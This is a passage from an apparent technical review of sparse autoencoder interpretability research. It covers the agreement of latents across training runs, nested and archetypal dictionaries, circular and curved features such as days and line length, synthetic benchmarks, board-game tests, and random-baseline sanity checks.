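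$$\frac{\sum \|\Delta' - \Delta\|^2}{\sum \|\Delta\|^2} \leq 0.25$$

where the sums run over 500 images. A partner whose effect has the right direction but only half the size would just pass.

| Layer and dictionary | Latents active on average | Pairs that pass | Pairs that pass when both cosines exceed 0.7 | Latents that pass in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 latents | 552 | 12% | 59% | 8% |
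| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 latents | 223 | 41% | 79% | 33% |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents | 76 | 70% | 89% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li matched latents with those of a dictionary whose directions stayed random, or when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents, so the passing pairs are not a coincidence. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, about two in five of the pairs that Paulo and Belrose's similarity threshold would count as shared had different effects.

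A match may fail because the second dictionary divides the same feature among several latents. Li tested this by replacing the single partner with a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second dictionary's latents, fitted to reproduce the first latent's contribution. Of the 544 to 2,048 pairs without a close match in each setting, at most 11 passed. Splitting a latent into a few simple pieces therefore doesn't explain most of the disagreement in these encoders.

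### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent absorption by training dictionaries of several sizes at once. The first $m_1$ latents form a small dictionary, the first $m_2$ a larger one that contains it, and so on up to the full size. Each of these has to reconstruct the activation on its own. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on them, the loss is

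$$L = \sum_{m} \left(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m\right)$$

For example, Ghosh and colleagues' 16,384-latent Matryoshka dictionaries have inner dictionaries of 512, 1,536, 3,584 and 7,680 latents. General features tend to end up in the smallest one because they reduce the error on many vectors.

In the "short" example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the latent for "starts with s". On "short", it reconstructs $(1-\delta)f_1$, so its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$. Absorption now has a cost. Including the L1 penalties on both dictionaries, the part of the loss on "short" that depends on $\delta$ is

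$$\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta$$

which is smallest at $\delta = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best dictionary absorbs a tenth of the general feature, where an ordinary autoencoder would absorb all of it.

The disadvantage is that the inner dictionary has one latent for two correlated features, which causes hedging. In the example with 16,384 latents, three of the four inner dictionaries are smaller than 4,096 latents, where Chanin and colleagues found the most hedging. They say Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging. To balance the two, they propose giving each level of the loss its own weight. They report that this makes the latents correspond more cleanly to single features, although neither problem disappears.

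### Making runs agree

Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced for vision models in 2025, restrict the directions that a dictionary can learn. In the strict version, each direction is a weighted average of real activation vectors, with no negative weights. This keeps training from drifting towards arbitrary directions that happen to reduce the loss. But these dictionaries may be stable for other reasons. Li cites later work by Brzozowski and Chung, who traced this to how the dictionaries are initialised and how their stability is scored.

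The restriction could also cause a kind of absorption. If "poodle" never occurs without "dog", every activation vector that contains $f_{\text{poodle}}$ also contains $f_{\text{dog}}$. Averaging these vectors can't remove $f_{\text{dog}}$, so an archetypal dictionary can't have a direction for "poodle" alone. Every run might then produce the same mixture of the two.

Researchers can also train several dictionaries together. Paulo and Belrose mention a 2024 study in which Marks and colleagues improved TopK dictionaries by training two from different seeds and pushing them to align. A simpler method is to train dictionaries separately and keep only the latents that recur. Nine runs take nine times the compute of one, and this method discards latents that are easy to interpret but don't recur, such as the one for Supreme Court citations.

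Keeping every latent from every run, on the other hand, leaves too many. In nine dictionaries of 32,768 latents each for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the latents in each dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. That is about 11,500 unmatched latents per dictionary, or over 100,000 in total.

### A larger set of features, or no fixed set

These disagreements may arise because the model has a definite set of features, far larger than any dictionary, and each run finds a different part of it. It is also possible that no such set exists, and each run divides up the same activations in one of many equally good ways.

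If runs sample from a larger set of features, combining more runs should eventually turn up few new latents. The results from the nine runs rule out the simplest version of this idea, in which each run picks its latents at random from a fixed set and every feature is equally likely. Under that version, a 42 percent overlap between two runs would imply a set of about 78,000 features, and the chance that a latent is missing from all eight other runs would be $0.58^8$, or about 1 percent. The actual share was 35 percent, and Paulo and Belrose found that it seems to be levelling off above zero as they add runs.

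In a more realistic version, common features turn up in every run and rare ones only occasionally. This fits Peng and colleagues' theorem about small dictionaries, and it could explain why agreement falls as dictionaries grow, since larger ones include more rare features. But rarity doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The most frequently active latents recurred in all nine runs and the rarest in none, but between these extremes, many unshared latents were active more often than the shared ones.

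If there is no fixed set, groups of latents from different runs should cover the same space but have different directions within it. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues that found this pattern. The latents that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and they fell into small groups whose subspaces recurred across seeds. The blue square shows how this could happen, because the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries cover the same space.

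In Li's test, weighted sums of several latents from one run rarely matched a latent from the other. This seems to be evidence that the two runs didn't merely divide the same activations differently. But encoders aren't linear, so two dictionaries could cover the same subspace and switch their latents on for different inputs, and then no weighted sum would match.

Some features seem to exist independently of any one training run. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on two transformers that differed only in their random seeds. A typical latent's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its closest counterpart in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Both transformers learned from the same text, though, so the latents could partly reflect patterns in that text that any dictionary would pick up.

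Dictionaries can disagree even if a true set of features exists. Absorption and hedging produce wrong latents even in artificial data where the true features are known, and training from different seeds can get stuck in different poor solutions. On present evidence, it seems most likely that a core of features is real enough to recur across training runs, while much of the rest of a list depends on how the dictionary was trained.

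Experiments on the model can sometimes decide between two dictionaries that disagree. In the coloured shapes example, one could change "blue" to "red" along the colour direction and compare how the model's output changes for squares, circles and triangles. If the change is the same for all three, the model uses colour independently of shape, and the six-latent dictionary is right. If blue squares have an effect that "blue" and "square" don't produce together, the model has a separate feature for blue squares, which the six-latent dictionary is missing.

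## Features that are not single directions

A latent has one direction and one strength, but some features seem to need more than that. For example, language models place the seven days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. This may be one reason why dictionaries trained with different seeds contain different latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many different sets of latents can cover the same curved shape equally well.

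### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circles by grouping the latents of trained SAEs. They expected sparsity training to cover a circle with many latents that have similar directions, instead of two latents that are nearly always active together. Their method has three steps:

1. Link latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold, and treat each connected set as a cluster.
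2. Reconstruct activations from one cluster's latents alone, skipping vectors on which none of them is active.
3. Plot the results along their main directions of variation and look for shapes.

In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in order. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

Two unrelated features also fill two dimensions, so the team needed a test for features that don't break down into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. In practice they use two scores. One is the lowest mutual information between the axes over all rotations, which is high when the parts can't be made independent. The other is the largest share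 of points that fit in a thin band around a line:

$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

Here $f$ is a point in the plot and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, the projection onto Monday's direction would be zero for the other six days. If the days instead form a regular heptagon, no line passes through more than two of them. Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the two scores combined, though another way of combining the scores put months 105th.

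These scores are purely statistical, so the team also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems with days and 125 of 144 with months. Llama 3 8B solved 29 with days and 143 with months. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, even though it has the circles too.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle. They set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average, so that later layers couldn't get the original day from elsewhere in that vector. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. A plane taken from the SAE cluster worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the prompts, and it also worked on nearby layers where the fitted plane failed.

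This shows that the models read the day from the circle, but they may not do the addition by rotating it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that the circle behaves more like seven separate points.

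Moving an early-layer activation around the circle of days at constant speed barely changed the output near each day but changed it quickly in between. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day outside the circle.

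The space between days on the circle doesn't seem to represent uncertainty either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre and stayed close to one day's angle. Days are discrete, though, and activations for a continuous quantity such as colour might lie all along its curve.

### A curve for line length

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of its variance.

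The model represents the character count along a curve, which ten latents from a large dictionary reconstruct closely, with slight kinks. Each latent is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two are active at a time. A linear probe also predicts the count with $R^2 = 0.985$, so a researcher who only trained a probe might conclude that the model stores it along one direction.

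Removing the six-dimensional subspace harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing one count's average vector with another's within those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head therefore responds strongly when the line is almost full.

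### Why ordered quantities form curves

Storing 150 counts along a single direction would either put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart or require enormous vectors for the largest counts. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps the counts distinct using vectors of similar length, and a layer can rotate the curve, as the attention head does. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) adds that a weighted sum can compute more functions of a quantity from a bent curve than from a straight line, such as the square of the quantity as well as the quantity itself.

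The training text could produce curves even if the model had no use for them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months occur near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Simple word-embedding models learn the main patterns in a table of these co-occurrences. If every entry depends only on the distance around a cycle, the patterns are sines and cosines, and month $t$ gets the coordinates

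$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\; \dots\right)$$

The first pair forms a circle, and the later, smaller pairs add ripples. For a sequence with two ends, such as years, the theory predicts an open curve. Its predictions also match the activations of large language models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings. The circle remained when researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

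Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, also found cyclical structures in small models trained only to store which words occur in a text. A circle in a plot is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the circle to compute. GPT-2's circles might come from word statistics, since it can't do the arithmetic.

### What an SAE does to a circle

Take a feature whose value is a point on a circle of radius 1, and ignore the autoencoder's constants. If only one latent can be active, the best reconstruction of a point at angle $\theta$ from the latent's direction has a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. With $n$ evenly spaced directions, the worst points are $\pi/n$ away from the nearest one. Keeping the error under 1 percent everywhere requires

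$$\sin^2(\pi/n) < 0.01$$

which takes 32 directions. If two latents can be active together, three directions 120 degrees apart rebuild every point exactly, because each point lies between two of them. (A standard one-pass encoder can't compute these strengths exactly. It needs four directions, such as right, up, left and down.)

An L1 penalty has a different effect. When two neighbouring latents rebuild each point exactly, their strengths add up on average to

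$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

The penalty is 1.65 for three directions, 1.27 for four, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24, so each extra latent lowers it by a shrinking amount. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* when they trained SAEs on a circle. Dictionaries with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. The number of entries for one circular feature therefore depends on the sparsity rule as well as on the model.

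Bhalla and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B with five types of SAE. Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would span all the dimensions of a curved feature. At the other extreme, each latent would cover its own stretch of the curve. The trained SAEs fell in between, with many partly redundant latents whose ranges overlapped. With calendar years, for example, some latents responded to the last digit and were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Spreading a curve over many latents in this way could also explain why steering with a single latent often works badly, since it pushes the activation off the curve.

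### Curves can use up a dictionary

Covering a common curve more finely may take latents away from rare features. Michaud and colleagues model SAE training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature, so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs and $L_i$ is the loss on it. An ordinary feature needs one latent, and a second brings no benefit. A larger dictionary then keeps adding rarer features, as Templeton and colleagues observed. On a curve, every extra latent may help a little, and a small gain on a very common feature can outweigh a large gain on a rare one.

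Suppose the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ and frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that a dictionary of $N$ latents finds grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, using ten times as many latents would recover about seven times as many features. A single curve can reduce the number of features recovered. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a curve, a dictionary of 100 million latents recovered just 3 million features.

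Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for the true features. The effect also disappeared in their experiments when the feature's strength varied as well as its position on the circle, and the SAEs then stopped benefiting from extra latents early on. Engels and colleagues found that strength does vary in the circles for days and months, so the problem may be milder in practice.

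### Each type of SAE assumes a geometry

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares encoders by the region of activation space where a latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can't be active for a weak signal along a direction but inactive for both a strong signal and no signal.

A TopK latent activates only when its score is among the k highest, so the region where it activates is more flexible and can separate features that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every vector, which suits features that all have the same number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU can use one latent for a simple feature and several for a complicated one. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no single type of SAE suits all features, and designed one called SpaDE to handle both curved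 boundaries and differences in dimension. Dictionaries that differ only in their seeds share the same design, so comparing them can't reveal what that design misses.

### Features that last longer than a token

An ordinary SAE also treats each token's vector separately, and training usually shuffles the vectors. Some properties, such as whether an assistant's answer is wrong, belong to a longer stretch of text. Traces of such a property may spread over many tokens, and in each token's list the property may rank below latents for grammar and particular words.

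Temporal sparse autoencoders use the order of the text during training, for example by penalising latents that switch on and off between neighbouring tokens. This would favour properties that persist across tokens, but it could also make a latent look steadier than the information it represents in the model.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which averages the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and trains an SAE on the averages:

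$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

In an average over a 200-token turn, a feature with strength 1 on every token keeps that strength, while one with strength 1 on a single token falls to 0.005. With 50 latents active at a time, a turn-averaged SAE would give 50 entries for this turn, compared with 10,000 from an ordinary SAE, which lists latents separately for each token.

The researchers trained both kinds of SAE on activations from Qwen 2.5 7B and compared them on a turn where an assistant wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent was about incorrect answers in number puzzles.

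Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both kinds of list. It picked the right turn out of ten 74 percent of the time from turn-averaged latents, compared with 95 percent from ordinary latents, which often name specific words in the turn. But it preferred the turn-averaged list as a complete description 77 percent of the time. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. Averaging discards the order of events and nearly erases anything brief, so it would be a poor way to look for a deceptive intention that appears at only one token.

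### Finding groups, and naming them

If several latents share one feature, researchers have to work out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can miss real groups. Latents that together span a plane may be perpendicular, and those for distant parts of a curve needn't point the same way. They look instead at which latents are active together, using the Ising model from physics. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if not, they fit

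$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\right)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. After allowing for the other latents, a positive $J_{ij}$ means that two latents tend to be active together, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other. A positive value can be a sign of a shared feature, and so can a negative one, because latents for different parts of a curve are rarely active at once.

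The Ising method clearly separated nine latents chosen to represent colours, days and temperature into those three groups. A simpler measure of how often latents are active together also did so, but similarity of direction did not. When applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had specified in advance, for the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups.

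Naming a group is harder than naming a latent. An automatic label for one of Haiku's counting latents might describe the words that happen to occur 35 to 55 characters into a line. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated part of the study on open models and found that automatic labels often missed what such latents do in counting. For a group, someone also has to work out which quantity varies along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues at first trained probes for the wrong quantities, and made progress only after tracing how latents affected one another in a single prompt. They expect the problem to be worse for concepts with no obvious numerical scale.

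Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multi-dimensional features beyond those for days, months and years. They don't know whether models have few such features, whether their clustering missed them, or whether some high-scoring clusters represent something they failed to recognise.

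## Tests against known answers and random baselines

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. Researchers can instead test dictionaries on artificial activations built from features they chose, or on models trained on board games, where they know much of what a good model should track. They can also randomize parts of a dictionary, or train one on the activations of an untrained model, and see whether its scores get worse.

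### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activation vectors from a set of 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active in each vector at strengths around 1. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), giving each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents. They measured the cosine similarity between each true feature's direction and that of the closest latent.

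In one version of the test, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost no features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the 3,200 features.

In the other version, feature frequencies had a long tail, as they do in real text. The most common features occurred in about 6 percent of vectors and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The four types each explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones.

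Rare features again have little effect on explained variance. Feature frequencies in this test are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for almost 99 percent.

That doesn't explain how a dictionary can reach 67 percent with almost *no* correct directions. The likely reason is that 3,200 directions are a lot for 100 dimensions. Given any vector, the best match among 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 with it. A step of matching pursuit along that direction removes about 12 percent of the squared length, and after 20 such steps only about

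$$0.88^{20} \approx 0.08$$

is left. By this rough calculation, a greedy search through random directions would explain about 90 percent of the variance, which is more than the trained dictionaries managed with their one-pass encoders. Explained variance is close to useless as evidence in a space this crowded.

The test is also harder than it looks, because it has only 100 dimensions. L1 minimisation with random directions needs an estimated $2k\log(n/k)$ dimensions, or about 200 when 20 of 3,200 features are active. Even someone who knew every direction would often get the active features wrong. TopK's near-perfect score shows that the directions could still be learned, so the other three types failed because of how they were trained. But a language model has thousands of dimensions, and the 7 to 9 percent may not apply to it if its features are less crowded.

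TopK's advantage may not carry over to real activations either. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit leaves fewer wrong solutions for training to settle into. But on real activations, they found that TopK dictionaries beat random baselines by no more than the other types did. They suspect that TopK's earlier success was an artefact of the simple setup.

### Features with parents and siblings

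*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Other features are weakly correlated. The estimate for L1 minimisation is about 420 dimensions here, so the crowding is much milder.

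The dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think dictionaries for language models are also always too small. They treated each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974.

The vectors in this data are sparse sums of feature directions, so the linear representation hypothesis is true of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, not the hypothesis. Their experiment shows that SAEs can fail when the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't test whether the hypothesis is true of language models. There, the hypothesis could be false and the SAEs could also be faulty. Some of the failure in their experiment is probably hedging, because the dictionaries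 were deliberately too small.

The autoencoders with matching pursuit built in gave the best reconstructions but did poorly at finding features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into 256 dimensions instead of 1,536, these autoencoders explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Explained variance also rises in the calculation for random directions, where a greedy search with 4,096 latents and 25 steps would explain about 20 percent of the variance in 1,536 dimensions and about 70 percent in 256. A stronger search can use accidental overlaps to improve reconstruction without learning anything about the features, which may be one reason why it is so difficult to outperform simple encoders.

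Making the features more correlated also raised the explained variance while slightly lowering the F1 scores.

The two teams disagree about which type of SAE is best, even on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. With 20 latents active, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka best, though they didn't include TopK and measured recovery somewhat differently. Training settings probably matter as much as the type, and one team's ranking on synthetic data isn't a safe basis for choosing a design.

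### Chess and Othello

Artificial vectors contain only the structure that someone thought to put in. Board games offer a middle ground because the activations come from a trained network, but researchers still know a lot about what they should contain. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Although the models read only lists of moves, the chess model picks a legal move 99.8 percent of the time, and linear probes can read the board position from its activations.

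Karvonen and colleagues wrote down properties of the board that a good dictionary should capture. For chess there are 768 of the form "a white knight is on f3" (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece), plus some strategic ones, such as whether a piece is pinned. Their coverage score looks for the best single latent for each property $g$ in the catalogue $G$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\;\max_{i,\,t}\; F_1\big(z_i > t\,z_i^{\max},\; g\big)$$

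Here $z_i^{\max}$ is the highest strength that latent $i$ reaches, and $t$ is the fraction of that strength at which the latent counts as active. A dictionary scores 1 if it has a perfect detector for every property.

Another score, board reconstruction, allows latents that represent combinations of properties. It rebuilds the positions in 1,000 games using every latent that was at least 95 percent precise for some property on 1,000 other games. For example, a latent that is active only when White has castled on the king's side, with the king on g1 and a rook on f1, is a precise detector for both pieces, so it helps to reconstruct the board. It adds little to coverage, because it misses positions where the king reached g1 in other ways.

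The team trained more than 500 SAEs on each game. Some latents detected a knight on a particular square, and others detected a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Many tracked only surface properties, such as which move had just been written. The scores were sensitive enough to detect the improvement from a better training method, which replaces the L1 penalty with $\sum_i z_i^p$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, so the penalty gradually comes closer to counting the active latents. This method performed about as well as gated SAEs, which take more compute.

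Karvonen and colleagues point out that their catalogue reflects what they consider important. The model might represent the board position in units that no chess player would choose, and a dictionary that correctly recovered those units would then score low. The probes show that the position is in the activations, but not that the model stores it one piece at a time.

### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

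A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a score meant to detect learned features should be lower for it than for a trained transformer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token, and randomised everything else. They also used Pythia's published weights from before the first training step.

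In a control experiment, the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word received unrelated vectors.

In each dictionary, 100 latents were scored with fuzzing, where a language model judges whether marked words fit a latent's label. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In smaller models, the trained version scored more clearly above the randomised one. Bricken and colleagues had also found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

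It is less strange than it sounds that a random network gives interpretable latents. Suppose a vector is a sparse sum of features and a random matrix $M$ multiplies it:

$$Mx = \sum_i a_i\,(M f_i)$$

A random linear map turns a sparse sum into another sparse sum, with the same strengths along new directions. A random transformer also contains attention and nonlinear functions, so the argument isn't exact, but much of the text's sparse structure can still pass through. Each word starts from its own fixed vector, and a dictionary can recover that word several layers later. A label like "the word *stop*" is then correct and gets a high score. Heap and colleagues show with toy models that random networks might also add sparse structure of their own, and they leave open which explanation applies.

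So the label isn't wrong, but the random model does nothing with the property. What this experiment refutes is the step from "the latents have accurate labels" to "the latents are features that the model learned". It doesn't follow that latents from trained models are equally shallow, and Heap and colleagues found a measure on which the two differ. Let $q_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. The entropy is

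$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

which is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers work with more abstract properties. In the randomised models it stayed low. The control had high entropy too, because its latents responded to no consistent token, so entropy is informative only alongside a label score.

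The separation is clearer in chess, where, according to Heap and colleagues, Karvonen's team found that dictionaries extracted much more structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think the data explains the difference, because useful chess concepts needn't be as rare as most words are. Another likely reason is that the chess questions are harder. You can't tell from a single move whether a bishop is pinned, so a network that only passes along the current token gives a dictionary too little information to detect the pin.

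### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tried the opposite approach, with a trained language model and a partly random dictionary. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared normal SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder and the constants.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.
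- In the frozen encoder, each latent reads the activation along a fixed random direction, and training adjusts its threshold and the decoder.

In the headline comparison, the baselines scored close to normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting a concept from one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all three scores, since the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one.

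The distinction matters, because the soft-frozen decoder can learn quite a lot. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a true feature perpendicular to it. The rule allows the latent to move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

whose cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any latent's starting direction. That rules out an exact match, but it leaves room for every latent to lean heavily towards a feature. Its encoder row, which decides when it is active, is under no restriction at all.

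These are the scores for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 160 active on average. The second column gives the largest possible overlap between a latent's direction and a feature perpendicular to its starting direction:

| Dictionary | Possible overlap | Explained variance | Detection from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal SAE | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
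| Soft-frozen, similarity at least 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, at least 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, matched to the data | 0 | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 1 | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

"Matched to the data" means that the team drew the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. These directions tend to lie in the parts of the space where activations vary most, so this baseline reflects some information about the data.

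The causal editing test, called RAVEL, takes a sentence such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the latents' strengths on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The normal SAE scores about 0.72 and the frozen decoder about 0.56, though the frozen decoder reached up to 0.62 at other sparsity levels. Editing therefore depends on learned directions, although a direction that is still mostly random works surprisingly well. This is probably because later layers read features along directions nearly perpendicular to the random part, so they mostly ignore it.

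In the other two settings, layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, the normal SAEs scored only 0.51 and 0.53, too low for a tie with a random baseline to be informative.

Detection is different because a classifier that reads latents never uses the decoder. It depends only on when each latent is active, which training can still adjust freely when the decoder is frozen. The appropriate control is therefore the frozen encoder, which scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the normal SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this high score for random directions to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will track a given concept by chance. With five latents instead of one, the gap widened, with the frozen encoder scoring 0.73 and the normal SAE 0.85.

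In the interpretability test, the soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary's labels scored 0.88 on average. With the frozen encoder, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. The test used random texts as the inactive examples, so a broad label could pass easily.

With three training runs per setting, normal SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for detection from one latent and in 20 of 30 for editing, so "match" is too strong a word for the result as a whole. But the results do show that a dictionary can get a respectable score on any of these tests while a large part of it is random, so such a score isn't enough to show that the latents are the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same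 three baselines and report the gap on each measure.

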